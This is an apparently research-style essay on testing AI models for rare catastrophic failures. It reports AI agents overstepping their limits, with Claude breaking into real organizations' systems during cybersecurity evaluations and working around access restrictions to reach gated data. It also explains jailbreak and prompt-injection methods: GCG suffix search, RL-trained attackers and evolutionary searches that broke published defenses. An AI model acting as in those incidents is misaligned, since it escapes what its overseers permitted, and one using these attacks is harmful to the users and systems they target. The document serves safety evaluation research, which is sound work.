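# Can population-level selection find rare catastrophic AI behaviors that single-model testing misses?

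## Rare catastrophic behaviors and why ordinary tests miss them

A rare catastrophic behavior is something an AI model is very unlikely to do on any one use but that could cause severe harm if it happened once. Examples include an AI agent breaking into a real company's servers during a routine exercise and a chatbot giving out a working recipe for a poison gas. Developers look for such behaviors before they release a model, mostly by running it on test inputs and checking the responses. This works for failures that occur once in a hundred uses but works badly for those that occur once in a million. A widely used model gets enough traffic for such rare failures to happen every day.

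Population-level selection is another way to search for rare catastrophic behaviors. A tester works with many test inputs, attackers or models at once, keeps the ones that score best or differ most, varies them and repeats. Whether this can find behaviors that ordinary tests miss depends on why those tests miss them.

### Target models, judges and attacks

The target model is the model whose failures the tester wants to find. The tester gives it an input, the model responds with text or a series of actions on a computer, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's chatbots and used a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge all of them.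 Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a strict judge that flags borderline answers will report a higher failure rate for the same model.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail in order to learn how it fails. Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks (or of test scenarios) in which the target model fails. This rate means little unless the report says what is being counted. Kaur gives the example of the published safety record for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Four of 328 prompts (1.2%) led to a response that the judge rated worse than a plain refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad, so the record omits the share of bad responses, which is the rate that matters to users.

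### Triggered and spontaneous failures

A triggered failure happens on an input that someone built to cause it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures by having a language model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Every question was an attempt to get instructions for making the substance.

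A spontaneous failure happens on an ordinary input, without anyone trying to cause it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several. In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

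A method that finds one kind may miss the other, and there is some direct evidence of this. OpenAI keeps sets of "challenging prompts", real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether a new model's results on these prompts predicted if a given misbehavior would become more or less common after release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, which is about chance. A representative sample of ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time. The comparison covers only categories of disallowed content, such as sexual material, and the prompts came from users rather than professional attackers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a model's behavior on hard cases seems to be a poor guide to its behavior on ordinary ones. But ordinary traffic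 contains few skilled attacks, so a tester who only replays it will see few triggered failures.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails on one use in a million, and a developer tests it 10,000 times. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them pass is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%, so the developer has about a 1% chance of seeing any failure. Over a billion uses, the same model will fail about 1,000 times. Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, so those 1,000 failures could all happen within a day.

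The developer in this example will most likely hold a perfect record, and the question is what that record proves. Write p for the true failure rate and n for the number of independent runs. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which a perfect record becomes a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

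p ≈ 3/n

If a test produces zero failures in n independent runs, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications and concluding that the operations had no risk. The paper gives the rule as valid for n above 30.

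Kaur applies the rule to language models and calculates that a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. The 10,000 clean runs above give a bound of one in 3,333. A billion uses could then still produce 300,000 failures, or none, because the rule doesn't estimate how far below the bound the true rate is. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs.

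Tests become much less able to detect failures as those failures get rarer. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes a test without a single failure. Most of the figures come from Kaur, and the last row is calculated with the same formula.

| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
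| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Existing tests work reasonably well for the top row. For the bottom two rows, a test of 10,000 runs will usually find nothing, whether or not the failure exists. At a rate of one in a million, the same is true of a test of 100,000 runs.

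All this assumes that runs are independent, but in real test sets they often aren't. Test writers start from a modest number of templates and paraphrase each one many times, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the next. Kaur calculates that a set of prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, carries about as much information as an independent set 29% of its size.

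Agents that work in many steps raise a further difficulty. A dangerous task such as setting up a hidden server has several milestones, and testers often start the agent from a prepared state at each one and record whether it gets past. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record with no successes proves about an agent that can retry. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the goal is to show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The record shows this for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. With full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about Bp⁴ over B attempts when each milestone has success probability p. If the agent keeps its progress,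 the four successes can come at any point in the B attempts, and the probability is about (Bp)⁴/24, which grows far faster with B. Both results require that the agent never does better in the field than it did from the prepared states, which the test record cannot confirm.

### Fewer inputs and different inputs

Tests use fewer inputs than deployment, and their inputs also differ from the ones users send. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only on inputs like those in the test. If a failure occurs only on a type of input that the test set lacks, rerunning the set will never reveal it. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Part of that gap is deliberate, because the test prompts imitate attackers, while the real queries were mostly ordinary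 use. But the gap means that a clean AdvBench result places no limit on the rate of spontaneous failures.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that tries to remove the difference between test inputs and real ones. It takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. The inputs are therefore real, if slightly out of date, but there are still too few of them to catch very rare behaviors. OpenAI puts the method's limit at behaviors that occur about once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for anything rarer. It notes that a million-message run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. (The chance of catching it is about 10%.)

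Both shortfalls involve a quantity that Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled response to a given input shows the behavior. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer the hundredth. The failure rate per use is the average elicitation probability over all the inputs that users send. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, and they use the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk in a larger deployment.

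That average can hide very different situations. Suppose two models each fail once in a million uses. The first has an elicitation probability of one in a million on every input, so choosing inputs carefully doesn't help, and the tester needs a huge number of runs to see a failure. The second fails every time on one input in a million and never on the rest, so a tester who finds one of those inputs will see the failure on the first try. Any method that searches over inputs depends on dangerous models resembling the second.

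In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. The task in each was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody was trying to make Claude attack real companies, so these count as spontaneous failures, though the task already called for hacking.

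Anthropic later found a seventh run and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, but found no other case as severe. It also rebuilt the situation as a simulation and reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate would probably be lower in a fixed scenario, because an automated auditor was steering the model toward misbehavior. Even so, the contrast suggests that the failure was rare because the situation was rare. Testing before release had not revealed this behavior, and Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

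### Single-model testing and the selection loop

Single-model testing checks one finished model with either a fixed test set or one optimized attacker, a program or model tuned to produce inputs that make the target fail. A fixed set covers the situations its writers thought of. An optimized attacker can go beyond them, but it follows one line of improvement at a time.

Selection works on a population, a set of candidates that the tester keeps and compares at the same time. The basic loop is short:

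1. Score every member of the population. The score, or fitness, usually measures how badly the target model failed.
2. Keep some members by a fixed rule, such as the top tenth, or the best example of each topic.
3. Vary the survivors to make new members. Each such change is a mutation. For a written prompt it might be a new phrasing, a new setting for the story, or a splice of two prompts.
4. Repeat with the new population.

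The members of the population can be test inputs, attackers, or models. If they are test inputs, the loop breeds prompts or scenarios. If they are attackers, it breeds sources of prompts, each with its own way of writing inputs. If they are models, the tester trains or collects many versions of the target and watches which ones fail and how. To find the Anthropic incidents, a population of test inputs would have had to drift toward exercises that had a live connection and no permitted solution. The loop allows this, but whether it happens depends on how the intermediate inputs score.

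### The yes-or-no signal

Selection works only when candidates score differently. For many of the worst behaviors, the judge can only answer yes or no, such as whether an agent tried to break into a website, so all candidates score the same until one fails. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes most such behaviors as binary, "with no intermediate signal for a method to follow".

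If a population has 1,000 prompts and a failure occurs once in a million responses to prompts like these, every prompt in the first round will almost certainly score zero. With all the scores tied, the loop picks survivors at random and mutates them in no particular direction. The second round will almost certainly score all zeros too. Until a prompt triggers the failure, the loop does no better than random sampling, which takes a million runs on average to find the failure once. After that, the loop can copy the failing prompt, vary it and test which changes make the failure more frequent.

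Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand. The trained robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the robot's entire training had used. The team also compared 50 versions of the robot by random testing, but 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. They ruled out the cross-entropy method, a standard selection loop that keeps the best-scoring samples and draws the next round from a distribution fitted to them, because collecting enough falls would have taken far too many episodes.

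The team trained a predictor on falls by earlier versions of the robot, which had fallen often during training, and used it to pick out dangerous starting positions for the final version. In the median case, this cut the expected number of episodes needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33. The method assumes that the final version falls for the same sort of reasons as the earlier ones, so it would not help find a failure that appears only in the final version.

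There are other ways to give the search a graded signal to follow. With many models, a tester who knows the exact harmful words to look for can calculate their probability directly, and Jones and colleagues use this to measure elicitation probabilities too small to observe by sampling. A judge can also grade responses from harmless to harmful, so that selection can favor a partial refusal over a flat one. Xun and colleagues object that someone has to design such a grade carefully for each behavior. I would add that a loop that selects on a bad grade will fill its population with responses that look nearly harmful but don't lead to harmful ones.

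### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

Uesato and colleagues distinguish failure search, which looks for one failure, from risk estimation, which measures how often failures occur in ordinary use. The two are easy to confuse when asking about selection. A search can succeed by finding a single weak spot and staying there, but a risk estimate has to account for every way the model fails, weighted by how often each occurs.

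When failures are rare, a single one is strong evidence. Kaur compares a clean test, meaning one with no failures, with a single observed failure as evidence for telling a given failure rate from half that rate. With 520 prompts, the clean test is stronger evidence at rates above about 1.3 in 1,000. Below that, the single failure is stronger, and at one in 100,000 it provides more than 200 times as much evidence. A reproducible failure also settles whether the model is capable of the behavior, which no number of clean runs can do.

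Selection makes the second task harder, though. It fills the population with inputs that cause failures, so the share of failures in the final round depends on the search as well as the model. An attack success rate of 60% in that round doesn't show how often users will encounter the failure, which could be every day or never.

A tester also cannot apply the rule of three to a search that finds nothing, because each round depends on the one before. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it used, so a single evolutionary run with a million evaluations is still one trial. How much a blank result lowers the odds that the target is unsafe depends on how often the same search flags unsafe models and how often it flags safe ones. If it flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one blank run cuts the odds by a factor of nine. If it flags 85% of safe models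 instead, a blank run cuts the odds by only a third. To know which case applies, the tester has to try the search on a reference model with a failure already in place, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports having done so.

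## Gradient-based red-teaming

Gradient-based red-teaming improves an input step by step, using the target model's internal calculations to find changes that make a failure more likely. Because a language model is a series of calculations, a tester who has its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can work out how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of any given response. The gradient is the list of these effects.

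*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), the method that most later work builds on. GCG searches for a short string of tokens (words or fragments of words) that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

### How GCG works

The tester begins by writing down a target response. If the request is for bomb-making instructions, the target response might be "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Zou and colleagues use only the opening of an answer because a harmful answer could continue in many ways, and because a model that has started by agreeing tends to carry on. The search then tries to make this opening as likely as possible. If x is the full input, suffix included, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target response, the quantity to minimize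 is the loss:

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to give the target response, and it grows as that response becomes less likely. Each step of the search tries to lower it by changing one token:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. This gives, for every token in the model's vocabulary, an estimate of how far the loss would fall if that token stood there.
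2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Pick 512 of the shortlisted swaps at random, run the model on each and record the actual loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and repeat.

Step 3 is necessary because the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping one token for another is a larger change. The estimates still save a lot of work. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow two million single-token swaps, and GCG runs the model on only 512 of them in each iteration. The standard setting is 500 iterations, so one suffix takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations. The same number of ordinary test runs would have a 77% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

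At each step, GCG makes 512 variants, scores them and keeps only the best one. This is close to a selection loop, but the search follows a single line of descent.

### What gradients do well

GCG avoids the problem of yes-or-no scores because the loss changes even when the model refuses every time. Suppose a swap raises the probability of the target response from one in a billion to one in a million. A tester who samples responses would almost certainly see only refusals before and after, but the loss, measured in natural logarithms, falls from 20.7 to 13.8.

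Zou and colleagues created the AdvBench collection to test GCG. In the hardest task, the model had to output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings with Vicuna-7B, a small open model, while the best earlier method succeeded on 25. With Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57 and the best earlier method on 3. They also optimized a single suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama 2, and it worked on 84 of 100 requests that the search had not used.

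So a tester who has the model's weights and can describe the failure in advance can find inputs that random testing would almost never reach.

### Where gradients break down

Most companies don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so outside testers have to build suffixes on open models and hope they transfer. When Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful requests, at least one worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse, apparently because the suffix began to fit quirks of the open models. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) notes that some handwritten attacks transfer well but gradient searches find few like them. A developer has its own model's weights, so transfer matters less when it tests the model before release.

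The suffixes are also mostly unreadable. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, consider such attacks useful for learning how robust a model is, but unlike anything that real users, even hostile ones, would send. A GCG suffix proves that a triggered failure exists but is poor evidence about spontaneous failures.

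For rare catastrophic behaviors, I think the more serious limit is that someone has to specify the failure in advance. This is easy for a poison recipe, which has a predictable opening, but much harder for an agent, whose failure may lie in a series of actions. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GCG does not directly apply to agents, because they alternate between writing text and using tools, and gradients cannot pass through the tools.

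Even a tester who solved that problem would have struggled to find the incidents in which Claude broke into real companies during Anthropic's exercises. Hacking commands were the correct response in those exercises, so a loss that measured their probability would not have distinguished the failure from the intended behavior. The difference was whether the target machine was real.

### What newer gradient attacks have improved

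GCG can get stuck at a local optimum, a suffix that no single swap improves even though much better ones exist. To address this, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, split the usual 500 steps among several searches. They ran ten searches of 30 steps each, then continued from the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack's success rate on 200 HarmBench requests rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. When they transferred the suffixes to seven other models, the average success rate rose from 52.5% to 69.7%.

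Part of the gain came from the rule for choosing suffixes, which gave extra weight to the requests that were hardest to break. When the team used this rule only to decide which searches to continue, and picked the final suffix by its average loss, success on Llama 2 was 55.0%. The experiment is good evidence that a small population can beat a single search at the same number of steps. But it tested ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training, and these are not rare failures.

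Other papers change the individual step. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adds randomness to the choice of swaps so the search can move away from a poor suffix. *TAO-Attack* (2026) corrects the shortlist, because GCG can rank a token highly just for being far from the current one, above a token that lies in the gradient's direction. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) saves time by predicting the gradient from numbers already computed when the model scores a suffix.

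*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents, in most experiments Claude Opus 4.6, to design new attacks. The agent started with more than 30 published methods and their scores, wrote a new method, tested it, added it to the pool and repeated. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The best new method got 80% of 40 harmful queries past it, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning old methods, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima. The new methods all still need the model's weights and a target response.

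Some results cast doubt on how much the gradient itself contributes. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, compared GCG with an otherwise identical search that picked its 512 swaps at random. The target model had been trained with SecAlign to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. After 500 steps, the two searches reached almost the same average loss across 50 test cases. Which one did better in a single run depended heavily on the starting suffix and on chance. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, also matched gradient-based attacks with a random local search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defenses, used GCG against only one of them.

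Both random searches still used the model's token probabilities, so they kept the graded signal and gave up only the shortlist. This suggests that much of GCG's strength comes from the loss, which a population-based search could use too. But gradients can still help against hardened models. Pandya and colleagues got much better results by first applying GCG to a different loss, which measures how much attention the model pays to the attacker's text. This broke SecAlign versions of Llama 3 and Mistral in 57% and 75% of test cases.

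### Training an attacker model

Testers can also use gradients without access to the target's weights. They use reinforcement learning to train another language model to write attacks, so the gradient changes the attacker's weights instead of the tokens of one prompt. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and an update makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The attacks are usually readable text, and the trained attacker can write new ones with little compute.

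Several recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attacks on the same request with each other. If attack i gets reward rᵢ (1 for success, 0 for failure), its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In a group of 16 attacks with 4 successes, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group gives the attacker no training signal, which is the same yes-or-no problem as before. At one success per million attacks, an attacker that generates 1,536 attacks per round would need about 650 rounds, on average, to get its first success.

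### How trained attackers narrow

When successes are common enough to learn from, the attacker often undergoes mode collapse, in which a search or attacker narrows to a few similar solutions. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) examined where in training this narrowing starts. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and the target was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and its only reward was the judge's yes-or-no verdict.

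Tava ran three versions of the experiment for 24 iterations each. In the co-trained version, the target also learned, after every second iteration, to refuse attacks that had worked. In the frozen version, the target did not change. The half-step version matched the co-trained one, except that the attacker learned at half the rate.

After each iteration, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. Tava converted every attack into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and took the average distance d between attacks on the same request b. Attack diversity retention at iteration u compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

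ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.5 means that half the spread has gone.

| Arm | ADR at iteration 12 | ADR at iteration 24 | Attacks that succeed at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Half-step | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

All arms were scored against the original target, and the untrained attacker succeeded 4% of the time. Training made the attacker far more effective, but its attacks became much less varied. Retraining the target alongside the attacker delayed this loss of variety by about six iterations but did not prevent it. In the last four iterations of the co-trained arm, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words.

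Tava's explanation starts with a small advantage for attacks that most resembled a successful attack from the previous iteration. They succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that most resembled a failed one. This was true in all three arms, so the advantage didn't depend on a changing target. Rewarding only success can then make a slightly more successful style of attack dominant. Suppose, for simplicity, that one style succeeds 30% of the time and all others 20%, and that each style's share of the next round is proportional to its successes. If the more successful style starts with 5% of the attacks, it will have 87% after 12 rounds. This calculation doesn't involve gradients, so a population that keeps only its most successful attacks should narrow in the same way.

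Each arm was run only once, with one random seed, and the frozen and co-trained arms already differed by 0.16 in ADR at iteration 2, before their setups had diverged. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes three earlier co-trained runs with different seeds, which ended with ADRs of 0.61 to 0.63 while success rose. These runs make the eventual narrowing more credible, but their ADRs were already 0.70 to 0.76 at iteration 12, so the 0.891 in the table is unusually high and co-training may delay the narrowing less than it appears to. Attacks also grew longer during training, which accounts for some of the fall in ADR. Tava never changed the reward, so its role is an inference from the records.

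Narrowing matters because a high attack success rate can hide it. He et al. compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning to hijack an agent through prompt injection. During training, one succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts and the other in 33.39%. The team then trained a copy of the agent to resist each attacker's successful attacks and tested both copies against three new kinds of attack. Against the strongest new attack, the copy trained on the more successful attacker's attacks failed 47.5% of the time, and the other copy failed 27.5% of the time. The more successful attacker had apparently found many versions of the same weakness.

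### Rewarding diversity

If a reward for success alone causes the narrowing, the obvious reply is to reward variety as well. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the difficulty: automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. Beutel and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to get both variety and success. They had a language model write thousands of specific goals, each with its own test of success, and trained an attacker to make several attempts at each goal. The reward for an attempt was a product:

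R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

Each goal had a different example, which kept the attacker from drifting toward a single formula. The difference term was one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. In the full version, the team first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that the attacker was rewarded more for a new style than for a new subject. The team included the brevity term because the attacker could otherwise look more varied by adding irrelevant text.

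The main test used an attacker model about the size of GPT-3.5 to get unsafe responses from GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity scores are zero when all attacks are identical.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained on success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Rewarded for difference from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
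| Rewarded for difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker's success rate fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, and its attacks became much more varied. However, an attack counted as a success if a general filter classified the response as unsafe. By the tests for the individual goals, the two attackers with a difference reward succeeded only 3% of the time, so they had mostly ignored what the team asked them to elicit. The prompt injection result is easier to interpret because the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The attacker with the overall difference reward succeeded 42% of the time with a diversity of 0.20, compared with 2% and 0.23 for the untrained attacker. Results varied considerably between runs.

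*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) later found that a diversity reward sometimes produced a better and more varied attacker, but it also made training unstable and ruined some runs. In the same experiments, more successful attackers tended to be more varied, the opposite of Tava's pattern, so success and variety evidently don't always conflict.

The effect of a diversity reward also depends on how it measures difference. He and colleagues compared two attackers from methods designed to limit repetition. One method rewards distance between texts and the other encourages less predictable wording, but an attacker can satisfy either by rephrasing the same trick. PIPETTE, their own method, breaks successful attacks down into recurring components and gives extra reward to successful attacks that the known components can't explain. Agents trained on its attacks failed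 in 0% to 10% of tests against attackers that kept adapting to them. The team had also improved the agents' training, so the attacks explain only part of this result.

PIPETTE gives this bonus only to attacks that work. In Beutel and colleagues' reward, the success term is a probability, so a near miss can receive some reward, but a novel attack that comes nowhere near succeeding still receives almost none. Both rewards encourage an attacker to produce a variety of the failures it can already cause, but neither helps it much in reaching a failure that no attack has come close to causing.

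## Evolutionary red-teaming

Evolutionary red-teaming applies the selection loop to a population of candidate attacks. Researchers used such searches on image classifiers before trying them on language models. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, the One Pixel Attack, which evolved the positions and values of a few pixels until a classifier mislabeled the picture.

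The search needs only the target's outputs and a way to score them, so it can test agents that use tools and commercial models whose weights are secret.

### How the search works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical modern version. The team used it for prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, calendars and chat messages. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as sending an email to a stranger. The search has six steps:

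1. Fill the starting population. The first candidates can be known attacks or drafts by a language model.
2. Score every candidate. The tester plants the candidate in the material that the agent reads and runs the agent. A second language model, the critic, then rates the result from 1 to 10 and adds written comments.
3. Choose parents. Many genetic algorithms hold tournaments, in which they draw a few members at random and take the fittest. If each tournament draws five members from a population of 50, the fittest member wins 10% of them, whereas a purely random choice would pick it 2% of the time. Nasr's team mixed high-scoring candidates with random ones.
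4. Mutate and recombine. A language model, the mutator, reads the parents with their scores and comments and writes eight new candidates. Recombination means joining parts of two or more parents.
5. Replace weaker members with better new ones. Nasr's team used an archive sorted by descriptor, a method that belongs to quality-diversity search.
6. Stop at the first success or when the budget runs out. The budget here was 800 queries to the target.

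Nasr and colleagues added the critic because a yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish a candidate that almost worked from one that the agent ignored. The critic can rank the first above the second, and its comments give the mutator something to fix. The mutator can also use information about the defense. Against a defense called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the mutator had no information about it and 95% when the team described how it worked.

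A graded score can mislead the search, though. In the same project, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The high score revealed little about the defense, so the team checked its successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

The stopping rule also affects what a success rate means. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, report that their evolutionary search succeeded on every harmful request they tried, across 36 target models. In a subset of 211 requests to five models, the median search took 24 queries. They note that the judge that guided the search also produced the final success rate, and that each search stopped as soon as that judge accepted a response. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless responses, it has a 38% chance of making at least one such mistake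 over 24 independent queries, and an 87% chance over 100. The search would record that mistake as a success. A prompt that elicits a harmful response only 2% of the time may also end the search by luck, then fail 98% of the time when someone reuses it.

### Why a language model writes the mutations

Older genetic algorithms make changes without regard to meaning. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), for example, evolves suffixes by swapping segments between two parents and resetting one randomly chosen position. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that random changes seldom make a meaningful difference when very many are possible, and a trained model can propose better ones.

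Suppose changing 15 words in an attack would make it look like a routine office memo, and that it would then work. A search that swaps one word at a time has to pass through 14 half-finished versions. Most will be less convincing than the original, so selection will probably discard them before the memo is complete. A language model can write the whole memo in one step. It can also change the memo's supposed sender or translate it, and the result will still make sense.

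The idea comes from evolving computer programs. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model trained on code to mutate programs that build simulated walking robots. The model's training data included many edits by human programmers, so its mutations resemble changes a person might make. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for a type of robot absent from the original model's training data.

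Language models help with recombination too. Standard crossover cuts two texts and joins the pieces, which often produces nonsense. In REPRO, a language model reads several successful parent attacks that use different techniques and writes a new attack that combines those techniques. This small, open model fits on one consumer graphics card, so the method doesn't require a powerful attacker.

The drawback is that the search now depends on the mutator's knowledge. Nasr's team noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced. The attacks used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, all of which were already in the literature or on the internet.

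### Results against twelve defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but had mainly tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr's team broke most of the 12 with success rates above 90%.

One of the defenses was MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. The search also succeeded in 71% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by PIGuard, the most resistant detector.

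The results varied with the model behind the defense. This table shows the percentage of scenarios in which AgentDojo's fixed attack template and the evolutionary search succeeded on two models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
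| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the most relevant to hidden failures. The fixed template produced no failures, with or without a defense, while the search found failures in about half to three-quarters of the same scenarios. This is strong evidence that a clean result on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how a model behaves on inputs outside it.

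It is much weaker evidence that the search can find extremely rare behaviors. When the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in the conditions above, it typically took 38 to 110 queries. If each candidate had had only a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behavior, 800 queries would have succeeded in fewer than one scenario in a thousand. More queries might not have helped much, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The team thinks that running several searches in parallel would make better use of a larger budget.

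### Comparing evolution with other methods

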